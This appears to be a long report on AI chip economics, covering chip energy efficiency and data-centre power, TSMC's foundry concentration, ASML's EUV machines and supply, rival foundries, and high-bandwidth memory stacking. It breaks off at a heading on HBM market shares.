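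Higher wafer prices affect Nvidia much less than higher memory prices. A 10% rise in wafer prices would add about $110 to the cost of a B200, or 0.3% of its price. Higher wafer prices affect Taiwanese designers of cheaper chips far more. According to TechSpot, the increases planned for 2027 would cut these companies' gross margins by 4 to 5 percentage points if they could not pass the increases on to customers. They expect the higher costs to reach finished products around March or April, and some are prepared to drop their lower-end chips if customers refuse to pay more.

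## Energy efficiency and total power use

Dividing a chip's rated power by its peak speed gives the energy it uses per operation. By this measure, the 2016 P100 uses 14.1 joules per trillion 16-bit operations, and the 2024 B200 uses 0.44 joules, about 1/32 as much. The power needed to run the world's AI chips has still roughly doubled every year, because companies add computing capacity faster than efficiency improves.

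### Where a chip's energy goes

Much of the energy goes into switching transistors. A transistor's output and the wire attached to it store a small electric charge, which the chip must supply each time the output changes from 0 to 1:

switching power = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of the circuits (how much charge they store per volt), V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency, and α is the share of the circuits that change from 0 to 1 in an average clock cycle. Because the voltage is squared, cutting it by 30% about halves the energy.

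Some current leaks through transistors that are off, whether or not the chip is doing useful work. To run a chip fast at a lower voltage, engineers must also lower the threshold voltage at which its transistors turn on. Leakage rises about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in that threshold, which ended Dennard scaling.

Moving data takes energy too, and moving it farther takes more because longer wires have more capacitance. Reading HBM takes around 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 64 picojoules. At peak speed, an H100 uses only 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, including overheads. Fetching numbers can therefore take more energy than the arithmetic unless the chip uses each one dozens of times.

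Shorter numbers take less energy to compute with, because fewer transistors switch, and less energy to store and move, because they have fewer bits. Tensor Cores save energy by avoiding a separate instruction for each multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists other ways to save energy, including compressing data in hardware and, in the A100, removing surplus buffers for matrix multiplication.

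### Energy per operation

One watt is one joule per second, so an H100 drawing 700 watts at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second uses 700 / 989 = 0.71 joules per trillion operations. Zheng and colleagues give the 16-bit figures for the P100, A100 and B200. The other figures below are calculated the same way as the H100's, using dense speeds.

| Chip | Rated power | Joules per trillion operations, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
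|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 300 W | 14.1 | no separate 8-bit peak | not supported |
| A100 (2020) | 400 W | 1.28 | 0.64 | no 4-bit floating point |
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 0.71 | 0.35 | not supported |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 W | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| B300 (2025) | 1,200 W | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 1,800 W | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The rated power of the newest chips is uncertain. For the B300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 1,200 watts, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 1,100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 1,400 watts for the B300's generation and 1,200 for the B200's, probably for the versions Nvidia sells with its own CPUs. Nvidia's product page for Rubin lists no rated power, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* reports guidance of roughly 1,800 watts. AgentWiki lists a second mode at 2,300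 watts. At that power, Rubin's 16-bit figure would rise to 0.58 joules.

Energy efficiency for 16-bit operations improved 11-fold from the P100 to the A100, or 82% a year, mostly because of Tensor Cores. It improved only 2.9-fold over the next four years, or 31% a year, and has not improved since. The B300 uses about 20% more energy per 16-bit operation than the B200, and Rubin uses about the same as the B200.

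Recent efficiency gains have been largest for calculations that use fewer bits per number. The B300 is more efficient than the B200 only at 4 bits, while Rubin uses less than half as much energy per operation as the B200 at both 8 and 4 bits. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency rose 36% a year at 8 bits but only 12% a year at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure may somewhat understate Rubin's efficiency because it is based on rated power, which has to cover the heaviest load, and 16-bit work may draw less.

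AMD's MI355X uses about 13% more energy per 16-bit operation than Nvidia's B300. It is 1.12 times as fast, but Del Sozzo and colleagues put its rated power at 1.27 times the B300's.

### Why the published trends differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per watt grew 55.4% a year for the best Nvidia chip of each year since 2007, because speed grew 68.7% a year and rated power grew 8.6% (1.687 / 1.086 = 1.55). Zheng and colleagues find that energy per 16-bit operation fell 31% a year, which means efficiency grew 45% a year (1 / 0.69 = 1.45).

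The lowest estimate of efficiency growth at 16-bit precision is 40% a year, from *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). The most efficient chip in that analysis was Meta's custom MTIA, which performed up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. At that rate, MTIA used 0.48 joules per trillion operations, nearly matching the B200.

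| Estimate | Precision | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, best chip of each year | 16-bit | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | 16-bit | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Zheng and colleagues | lowest each chip supports | 72% | 1.3 years |
| Rahman | 16-bit | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 32-bit | 29% | 2.7 years |
| Epoch AI, machine-learning chips | 32-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |

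Epoch AI's overview of AI chips gives two inconsistent figures for energy efficiency, growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. Growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in about 2.1 years, close to the 2 years Rahman gives. The 2.7 years probably comes from the 2023 study, where it describes 32-bit arithmetic on GPUs in general. For leading AI chips at 16 bits, Epoch AI's data support growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

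The slower rate happens to fit recent chips better. In the overview's own example, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, released four years earlier, which implies a doubling time of 2.5 years. The faster 16-bit estimates all include the one-off gain from Tensor Cores, so the growth of 31% a year since the A100 is a better basis for projecting 16-bit efficiency. Judging by Rubin, even this may be too high.

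Memory bandwidth per watt has improved much less than operations per watt. Among the best chips, it grew 19.4% a year, doubling about every four years, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Generating text usually depends on memory bandwidth, so the energy it uses may not fall as fast as the energy per operation.

### Servers, cooling and actual power draw

Less than half of the electricity that enters an AI data centre reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI estimates the rest using Nvidia's specifications for systems with GB200s, which are B200s sold with Nvidia's own CPUs, and two surveys of cooling and power losses. The table applies Epoch AI's factors to a chip rated at 1,000 watts.

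| Use | Factor | Added power | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | | 1,000 W | 41% |
| Rest of the server, such as CPUs and links | 1.53 | 530 W | 22% |
| Other computing equipment, such as network switches | 1.14 | 214 W | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 1.40 | 698 W | 29% |

Multiplying the three factors gives 2.44, so the site needs 2,442 watts for each chip. The last factor, power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses the PUE at full load, when cooling needs the most power.

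Newer sites may have lower overheads. NVIDIA advertises a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU for the entire site. If each GPU drew 1.8 kilowatts, only 0.7 kilowatts would remain for everything else. With Epoch AI's overhead factors, each Rubin would need 4.4 kilowatts and the site could power only about 23,000. Rubin racks can use coolant as warm as 45°C, which reduces the need for refrigeration, but that alone could not explain the difference. NVIDIA may also be assuming that the GPUs run below their rated power.

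The measured power draw of chips in use is often below their ratings. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with published benchmark data. Each server had eight H100s and was rated at 10.2 kilowatts. Even during demanding training, average power was at most 76% of the rating, or about 970 watts per GPU including its share of the server. Estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37%, while a model based on the number of operations was off by about 11%.

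Energy use per useful operation is still well above figures based on peak speed. Meta's H100s each performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second when training Llama 3. If their servers drew 970 watts per GPU, a trillion useful operations took 2.4 joules, over three times the 0.71 joules calculated from the H100's specifications. Including cooling and the network would raise this to about 3.9 joules.

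The difference is larger when a model answers questions. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot's response to a 100-word message takes roughly 100 trillion operations and about 0.6 watt-hours, or 2,160 joules. At its 16-bit peak, a B200 would use only 44 joules for that many operations, or 108 with the site's overheads. The remaining factor of 20 must come from the time arithmetic units spend waiting for data, less efficient chips, and the share of the model's development energy included in the estimate.

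### Why total power keeps rising

The rated power of Nvidia's best chips has risen from 171 watts in 2007 to about 1,800 today. Most of the increase is recent, with rated power growing about 20% a year from the P100 to Rubin, compared with the 8.6% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues report for 2007 to 2025. Across all Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the rate was only 4.6% a year, because many are plug-in cards, which a standard slot limits to about 300 watts. Joining two dies in one package raises the power per chip without making each operation more efficient.

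The main reason for the rise in total power is the amount of computing capacity that companies buy. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth in the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter at a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth in their power follows from:

growth factor of power = growth factor of computing capacity ÷ growth factor of efficiency

If the total computing performance of newly sold chips grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4, the chips' rated power grows by a factor of 2.5 / 1.4 = 1.8 a year. Even if efficiency improved by the 55% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues find, rated power would grow by a factor of 1.6. Efficiency would have to improve 2.5-fold a year to keep the power of each year's new chips constant, and total power would still rise until operators retired old chips as fast as they installed new ones.

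Power use also tends to rise with spending. Epoch AI reports that watts per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at similar rates. Launch prices since 2020 fit this pattern. The A100 drew 27 watts per $1,000 of its price, the H100 21 and the B200 25. The older P100 drew 53, so the ratio has fallen since then. At the B200's launch price, $1 billion buys 25,000 chips rated at 25 megawatts in total, and the site needs about 61 megawatts to run them.

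### The world's AI power capacity

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, compared with peak demand of 31 gigawatts in New York State and 19 in the Netherlands. Epoch AI multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then multiplies the sum by 2.5 for overheads, so the chips themselves account for about 12 gigawatts. With the multiplier of about 2 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the total would be 24 gigawatts.

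The estimate is the power the chips would need if they all ran at full load at once. It includes chips awaiting installation and does not subtract retired ones, so actual consumption is lower. It leaves out smaller makers such as Cerebras and Intel, but Epoch AI does not expect them to change the result much.

More recently, in July 2026, Ostrovsky estimated only that AI computing uses tens of gigawatts. Ostrovsky also reports that the power requirements of data centres have been roughly doubling every year, which would bring the total for AI to about 60 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That is probably somewhat high, because it would mean an extra 30 gigawatts for AI alone. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026), the research firm Gartner expects demand from data centres of every kind to rise by only 28 gigawatts,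 from 104 in 2025 to 132 in 2026.

Gartner also puts data centres' electricity consumption at 447 terawatt-hours in 2025. That is an average of 51 gigawatts, about half of the 104 gigawatts of capacity. AI sites probably run closer to their capacity, since operators have a strong reason to keep expensive chips busy.

A single AI data center can now need as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest, with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

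### How far efficiency can still improve

Under Landauer's principle, a result from thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A B200 uses 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, enough to erase about 150 million bits at the minimum. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers requires far fewer erasures, so today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit.

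Conventional chips will reach a practical limit on energy efficiency much sooner. They use CMOS transistors, which switch by raising and lowering a voltage. At room temperature, lowering that voltage by 60 millivolts reduces the current through a transistor by at most a factor of ten, so making the current 100,000 times smaller when the transistor is off takes at least 0.3 volts. Leading chips run at roughly 0.7 volts. Halving that would cut switching energy to a quarter, but it would leave little margin for error and make the transistors much slower. Wires also use energy, because a signal has to charge the whole length of a wire, however small the transistors at its ends are.

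*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of CMOS chips by combining estimates of the minimum energy for switching, wires and leakage. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.0002 joules per trillion operations, which it puts at roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. This limit is about 520 times the efficiency of a B200 and 240 times that of Rubin, based on their dense peak speeds. These ratios are rough because the limit depends on how small engineers can make the circuits and how low they can set the voltage.

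A 240-fold improvement in energy efficiency would take about 16 years at 40% a year, or about 20 years at 31%. Progress is likely to slow before then. Much of the past gain came from Tensor Cores and from number formats with fewer bits, and a comparison at 4 bits already includes most of the gain possible from using fewer bits. Further gains will have to come mainly from lower voltages, smaller circuits and shorter distances between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

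## Why so few firms make leading-edge logic chips

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel use EUV lithography to mass-produce logic chips, such as the processor dies in AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them.

### How large TSMC's share is

Estimates of TSMC's market share differ because they are shares of different totals. Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of pure-play foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026. Zeng forecasts a 44% share for 2026 in a wider market that IDC calls Foundry 2.0. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of advanced-node fabrication.

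| Market | TSMC's share | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|
| Pure-play foundry | 75% | Making chips for other companies at old and new nodes, plus the packaging that foundries do |
| Foundry 2.0 | 44% | All of the above, plus companies that make their own non-memory chips, independent packaging and testing firms, and photomask makers |
| Advanced-node fabrication | about 90% | Only the newest nodes |

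The 44% forecast from March 2026 is probably too low. It implies TSMC revenue of about $158 billion in a $360 billion market, but TSMC is now heading for about $176 billion, based on quarterly figures in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) and *台积电法说会* (張), an account of TSMC's October earnings call. If the rest of the market has grown as IDC expected, TSMC's share will be about 47%.

Pure-play figures include many chips made on old equipment, such as those that control power supplies. They also raise Samsung's share, because Counterpoint Research has counted the logic chips Samsung's foundry makes for Samsung itself. The 90% figure is the most relevant one for AI chips, although it also covers phone processors. TSMC's share of AI chips alone may be even higher, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it for their main accelerators.

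Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. In the third quarter of 2026, shares of the pure-play foundry market were 75% for TSMC, 6.4% for Samsung, 5% for China's SMIC, 4% for UMC and 3% for GlobalFoundries. Those five shares give a score of 5,716, and the smaller firms that hold the remaining 7% add at most about 20. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

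Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is 1.7 here. Two years earlier, when TSMC had 66% of the market, the index was about 4,500, equivalent to 2.2 firms. At the advanced nodes, a 90% share gives an index of at least 8,100.

### Why production concentrates

A foundry pays for most of a factory, or fab, before it sells any of the wafers made there. Suppose a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion, can make 30,000 wafers a month and has to pay for itself in five years. The fab's cost per wafer, before materials, staff and electricity, then depends on how much of its capacity is used.

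| Share of capacity in use | Fab cost per wafer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $11,100 |
| 75% | $14,800 |
| 50% | $22,200 |

The fab would lose money on every wafer if it ran at half capacity and charged $20,000, Epoch AI's estimate of the price of a 3nm wafer. A second foundry therefore needs the money to build fabs and enough customers to fill them.

TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, partly to speed up 2nm production and advanced packaging, according to S&P Global (2026). That is about 35% of its expected revenue. Samsung, its closest rival, had foundry revenue of $3.26 billion in the second quarter, or about $13 billion a year at that rate, so TSMC's planned investment is nearly five times Samsung's foundry revenue. If Samsung also invested 35% of that revenue, it would spend $4.6 billion a year, less than a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical fab. Samsung can also draw on profits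 from memory chips, and Intel on profits from its own processors, which helps explain why both still compete at the leading edge.

Volume also improves yield. Engineers find the causes of defects by examining finished wafers, so a foundry that has processed more wafers has had more chances to find them. Suppose each doubling of the total number of wafers made reduces the defect density by 20%. A leader that has made eight times as many wafers as its rival is three doublings ahead. If the rival has 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the leader has about 0.10. The table applies the earlier yield formula to both defect densities.

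| Die | Rival's yield | Leader's yield | Wafer discount the rival must offer to match the leader's cost per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 100 mm² | 82% | 90% | 9% |
| AI processor, 814 mm² | 20% | 43% | 55% |

A rival's process can be competitive for phone chips but still far too expensive for AI chips. Switching off faulty cores reduces this cost disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it. A new entrant usually has to learn on small dies first, but the most profitable orders are now for large ones.

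Customers' commitments further strengthen the leading foundry. Fabs take two to three years to build, SemiAnalysis founder Patel says in the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. A foundry must start building before its customers have finished designing their chips, which is less risky if they have promised to buy. Nvidia reserved capacity at TSMC early and is now its largest customer. TSMC plans to start volume production of its A14 node in 2028, and says more customers are helping to develop it than were involved in 2nm at the same stage.

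These customers can't easily move a finished design elsewhere, because they laid it out with one foundry's process design kit, which contains that foundry's design rules and electrical models. Designers also use ready-made blocks, such as memory interfaces, that engineers have tested on one particular process. To switch foundries, customers have to replace these blocks, redo the physical layout and pay for new photomasks. A company that wants two suppliers for the same chip has to pay for much of the design work twice.

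A foundry that falls behind on one node tends to start the next one with fewer customers, less revenue and less experience. Intel led the industry until it ran into trouble with its 10nm process, which reached large-scale production in 2019, about three years late. TSMC's 7nm process, which packs transistors about as densely, had entered volume production in 2018. Intel later hired TSMC to make parts of its own processors.

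Many other companies gave up making leading-edge chips. In the early 2000s, more than twenty made chips at 130nm, then the leading edge. IBM left in 2015, paying GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its factories. In 2018 UMC decided not to develop nodes beyond 12nm, and GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7nm process. Both still profit from chips made on older nodes, which need far less investment. SMIC has since reached 7nm without EUV machines, but export controls limit its further progress.

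### How an EUV machine works

The width of the smallest line that a lithography machine can print follows the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 uses to explain the company's progress:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ depends on the rest of the process and is typically 0.3. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they can print features of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines with the usual aperture of 0.33 can print features of about 12 nanometres, and the newest "High-NA" machines, with an aperture of 0.55, can print features of about 7 nanometres.

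Producing and controlling this light takes several steps:

1. The machine releases a stream of tiny droplets of molten tin into a vacuum, because air absorbs EUV light.
2. A laser hits each droplet three times. The first two pulses spread out the tin, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light.
3. Mirrors direct the light onto the photomask. Lenses would not work because glass absorbs EUV light too, so even the mask is reflective.
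4. More mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer.
5. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then shifts, and the machine scans the next area.

A lithography scanner can expose at most 858 mm² of a wafer at once, so the H100's 814 mm² die is close to the largest possible. To move fast enough, the mask and wafer must accelerate at about nine times gravity, according to Patel, yet each new layer must line up with those below to within about 3 nanometres.

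A 3nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, of which about 20 use EUV. Cheaper DUV machines print the other layers. DUV machines can also print finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures, but each extra exposure needs its own mask, adds time and creates more chances for defects.

### Why only ASML makes them

ASML, based in the Netherlands, competes with Canon and Nikon in DUV machines but has no rival in EUV. It introduced its current line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first one for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. The High-NA version took almost another ten years. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and helped fund its research. A rival would need similar support for a machine that might take a decade to get working, and chipmakers would have little reason to provide that support while ASML's machines keep improving.

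The rival would also have to find its own optics. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's mirrors and lenses, under an exclusive arrangement. The mirrors have many very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, and a small flaw in their shape can blur the pattern. ASML tells investors that Zeiss's capacity limits the number of machines it can build, and that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers.

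An EUV machine costs about $300–400 million. Patel argues that ASML has never raised prices by more than its machines have improved. ASML's gross margin was 52.8% in 2025, well below those of TSMC and Nvidia, even though its monopoly is more complete. This may be because ASML relies on a few powerful buyers. Its largest customer accounted for 24% of sales that year, and its two largest for 38%.

### How many machines there will be

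ASML is expanding faster than it planned at the start of 2026. The table covers EUV machines with the usual aperture, which ASML calls low-NA. The figures for 2026 onwards come from the company's second-quarter results (ASML, 2026).

| Year | Low-NA EUV machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 42 | sold |
| 2025 | 44 | sold |
| 2026 | about 65 | capacity |
| 2027 | about 85 | planned |
| 2028 | 104 to 110 | under study |

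The range for 2028 depends on whether ASML's "another 30%" refers to capacity in 2026 or in 2027. In April, ASML expected to ship only 60 machines in 2026 and to have capacity for 80 in 2027, according to SemiWiki. Earlier in the year, Patel predicted that ASML would make a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. It may now reach that number by 2028.

Much of the increase should come from building machines faster. ASML wants to ship each machine 15 or 16 weeks after starting production, down from 22, partly by testing less, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. If Zeiss and the other suppliers kept up, a 15.5-week schedule could produce 42% more machines in the same factory space, more than enough for the growth planned for 2027.

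### How machine numbers limit wafer output

The number of wafers that an EUV machine can expose in a year is:

exposures per year = wafers per hour × share of time running × 8,760

Patel assumes that one EUV machine processes 75 wafers per hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives about 591,000 exposures a year. With 20 EUV layers per wafer, that is enough for about 29,600 finished 3nm wafers a year, or 2,460 a month. Zeng reports that TSMC is aiming for 165,000 3nm wafers a month. That would take 67 machines, slightly more than ASML's entire low-NA capacity for 2026.

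The result depends heavily on machine speed. ASML specifies 220 wafers per hour for its latest low-NA machine, almost three times Patel's figure. Real production is slower because difficult patterns need more light, and many machines in use are older models. The last column below uses Patel's estimate that making the Rubin chips for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity takes 2 million EUV exposures.

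| Wafers per hour | 3nm wafers per machine per month | Machines for 165,000 wafers a month | Machines per gigawatt of Rubin capacity a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2,460 | 67 | 3.4 |
| 150 | 4,930 | 33 | 1.7 |
| 220 | 7,230 | 23 | 1.2 |

The 2 million exposures cover 55,000 wafers at 3nm, 6,000 at 5nm and 170,000 memory wafers. The 3nm wafers account for 1.1 million exposures, so almost half of the demand for EUV comes from the other two, mainly memory. Logic and memory makers therefore compete for the same machines.

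Patel's estimate of 55,000 3nm wafers per gigawatt looks high. At the density Nvidia advertises, a gigawatt supports 400,000 Rubin GPUs. With two dies per GPU and 38 working dies per wafer, as in the B200 estimate, the GPUs would need only about 21,000 wafers. CPUs, network chips and packaging failures add to this, but they would have to account for another 34,000 to reach Patel's total. If a gigawatt needed 30,000 3nm wafers in total, it would take a quarter fewer exposures.

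Even at Patel's slower speed, ASML's machines are a small part of the cost of AI capacity. The three and a half machines he allows per gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Buyers of AI chips could easily afford more machines, but ASML and its suppliers need time to make them.

ASML can also increase output by upgrading machines that chipmakers already own, and it has been bringing them up to the latest specification. Its latest low-NA model is specified to run 37% faster than the one before. An estimate that counts only new machines leaves out the gains from upgrades.

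Another way around the limit would be to make AI chips in older 7nm fabs, which need little or no EUV. Patel considers this possible if computing power becomes valuable enough, but expects performance to fall by more than a comparison of peak speeds suggests. A less dense process fits less computing power on each chip, so a model has to run on more chips and spends more time and energy moving data between them.

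It is unclear whether EUV machines already limit the supply of AI chips. After ASML raised its plans in July, Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* quoted an analyst who said the constraints were easing. But in October, ASML warned that its planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). ASML's warning carries more weight because it accounts for the higher plans. New machines arrive a little over a year after an order, and new fabs take even longer, so the shortage of the next two years partly results from how many fabs chipmakers began building in 2024 and 2025.

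### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung's main problem is the yield of its 2nm process (SF2). In every quarterly update from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Counterpoint Research named improving yields as the foundry's priority or the key to winning orders. Zeng reported gradual progress in March 2026. The early SF2 products were a phone processor and cryptocurrency-mining chips. Both are typically much smaller than an AI processor, so they provide little evidence of whether Samsung could make large dies at a competitive cost.

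Samsung has some important customers, including Tesla, which has signed a $16.5 billion agreement that runs to the end of 2033. Samsung has also won orders for AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU. The Tesla contract averages about $2 billion a year, or 15% of the foundry's current revenue. It can help Samsung fill a fab and gain experience, but it is too small to pay for a new generation of fabs every few years.

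Samsung's foundry is losing market share even though its revenue is growing. The pure-play market grew 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung's share slipped from about 7% to 6.4%. These figures imply that its revenue grew by roughly a quarter. Some of that growth came from higher prices and from the 4nm base dies used in HBM stacks.

Intel has shown that it can manufacture at the leading edge again. Its 18A process went into volume production in late 2025 with Panther Lake, a laptop processor, followed by a data-centre processor. Intel designed both chips itself. Zeng reports that leading US companies in high-performance computing have begun evaluating 18A-P, an improved version. An evaluation may involve only a few test wafers, so it is much weaker evidence than an order.

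Outside orders matter even more for 14A, Intel's next process. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or cancel 14A if it failed to win a significant external customer. Its own processors might not fill enough fabs to justify the investment. But customers are reluctant to design chips for a process that might never reach production. Breaking this deadlock would probably take a large advance commitment like Tesla's to Samsung.

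Rapidus, founded in Japan in 2022 with government support, is trying to start at 2nm without having made chips on any earlier node. It is developing its process with IBM. In July 2025 it announced working transistors from its pilot line in Hokkaido, and it aims to start mass production in 2027. Working transistors are an early milestone, since a large AI die needs tens of billions of them without a fatal defect. Rapidus also has no in-house chip business to place its first orders. Even if it meets its schedule, it is unlikely to make many AI chips before the end of the decade.

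### Is the shortage weakening TSMC?

TSMC cannot make as many advanced chips as its customers want. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that the shortfall was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). The shortage and TSMC's price increases both give customers reason to try other foundries. In early 2026 Counterpoint Research expected orders to move to rivals as TSMC adjusted its capacity, and it later said SMIC was benefiting from overflow from abroad.

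So far, these orders have been small compared with TSMC's own growth, and its overall share has still risen. TSMC's revenue grew by $6.5 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, while Samsung's foundry revenue grew by about $0.2 billion, or 6%. Much of the overflow is for older nodes, where customers can change foundry more easily and TSMC has been cutting capacity.

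Revenue lags customers' choices, however. A customer that chose Samsung or Intel in 2026 would have to finish a design, test it and wait for the foundry to raise output, so most of the revenue would come in 2028 or later. By then TSMC will also have more capacity. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way, and an additional 3nm fab should start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张. In October, TSMC raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to 44% but left its investment budget for the year unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027, and some predict as much as $90 billion.

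TSMC's technology plans are more open to question because it will not adopt High-NA EUV until 2030, later than some competitors. Wei argues that the machines will be mature and cheap enough for mass production by then. If he is wrong, a competitor with several years of High-NA experience could gain an advantage in density or cost. But the machines alone would not give that competitor TSMC's yields or customers, and until then TSMC can keep using several low-NA exposures for the finest layers.

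For now, the shortage seems to be strengthening TSMC's position in negotiations. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said the company was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly. One example is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, which could have given TSMC's customers another supplier. TSMC is now discussing whether it could use the factory's capacity itself, and Wei says several arrangements are possible, provided that TSMC runs it.

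## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A processor die must be packaged with memory before it can work as an AI chip. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC does most of the packaging. In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together bought about 90% of the world's HBM and used most of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but they used only about a tenth of leading-edge logic wafers.

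### How manufacturers build an HBM stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge. Ordinary DRAM sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor and connects to it through relatively few wires. To make HBM, manufacturers stack 8 to 16 DRAM dies and connect them vertically.

The manufacturer etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, which leaves a layer of silicon thinner than a human hair. A base die at the bottom of the stack exchanges data with the processor and directs it to the right layer. SK Hynix joins the dies by melting the solder between all the layers at once and then filling the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the dies and press them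 together with heat.

A stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, can be up to 775 micrometres high, the thickness of a single unground wafer. With 12 memory dies and a base die, that leaves less than 60 micrometres per layer, including the joints. Dies this thin bend and crack easily, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of success, 89% of 12-die stacks work, but at 97% per layer only 69% do.

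These losses are one reason a gigabyte of HBM takes more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Another is that the vertical connections and the circuits for the wide interface take up space that could have held memory cells. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, needed about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as DDR5, the standard memory for servers and PCs. For example, if HBM dies needed twice the area per gigabyte and 70% of them ended up in working stacks, the ratio would be about 2.9 (2 / 0.7). At Micron's ratio, the 288 gigabytes in one Rubin GPU use about as much wafer area as 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 108 phones with 8 gigabytes each.

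HBM4 doubles the number of data wires per stack from 1,024 to 2,048. Each of Rubin's eight stacks delivers 2.4 terabytes per second, compared with 1 terabyte per second for each stack in the B200. The extra wires account for a factor of 2 in this increase, and faster signals for a factor of 1.2. Manufacturers have begun making the base die of each stack on logic processes. TSMC makes the base dies for SK Hynix, and Samsung makes its own at its foundry, so memory production now uses some foundry capacity.

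### Shares of the HBM market and the start of HBM4

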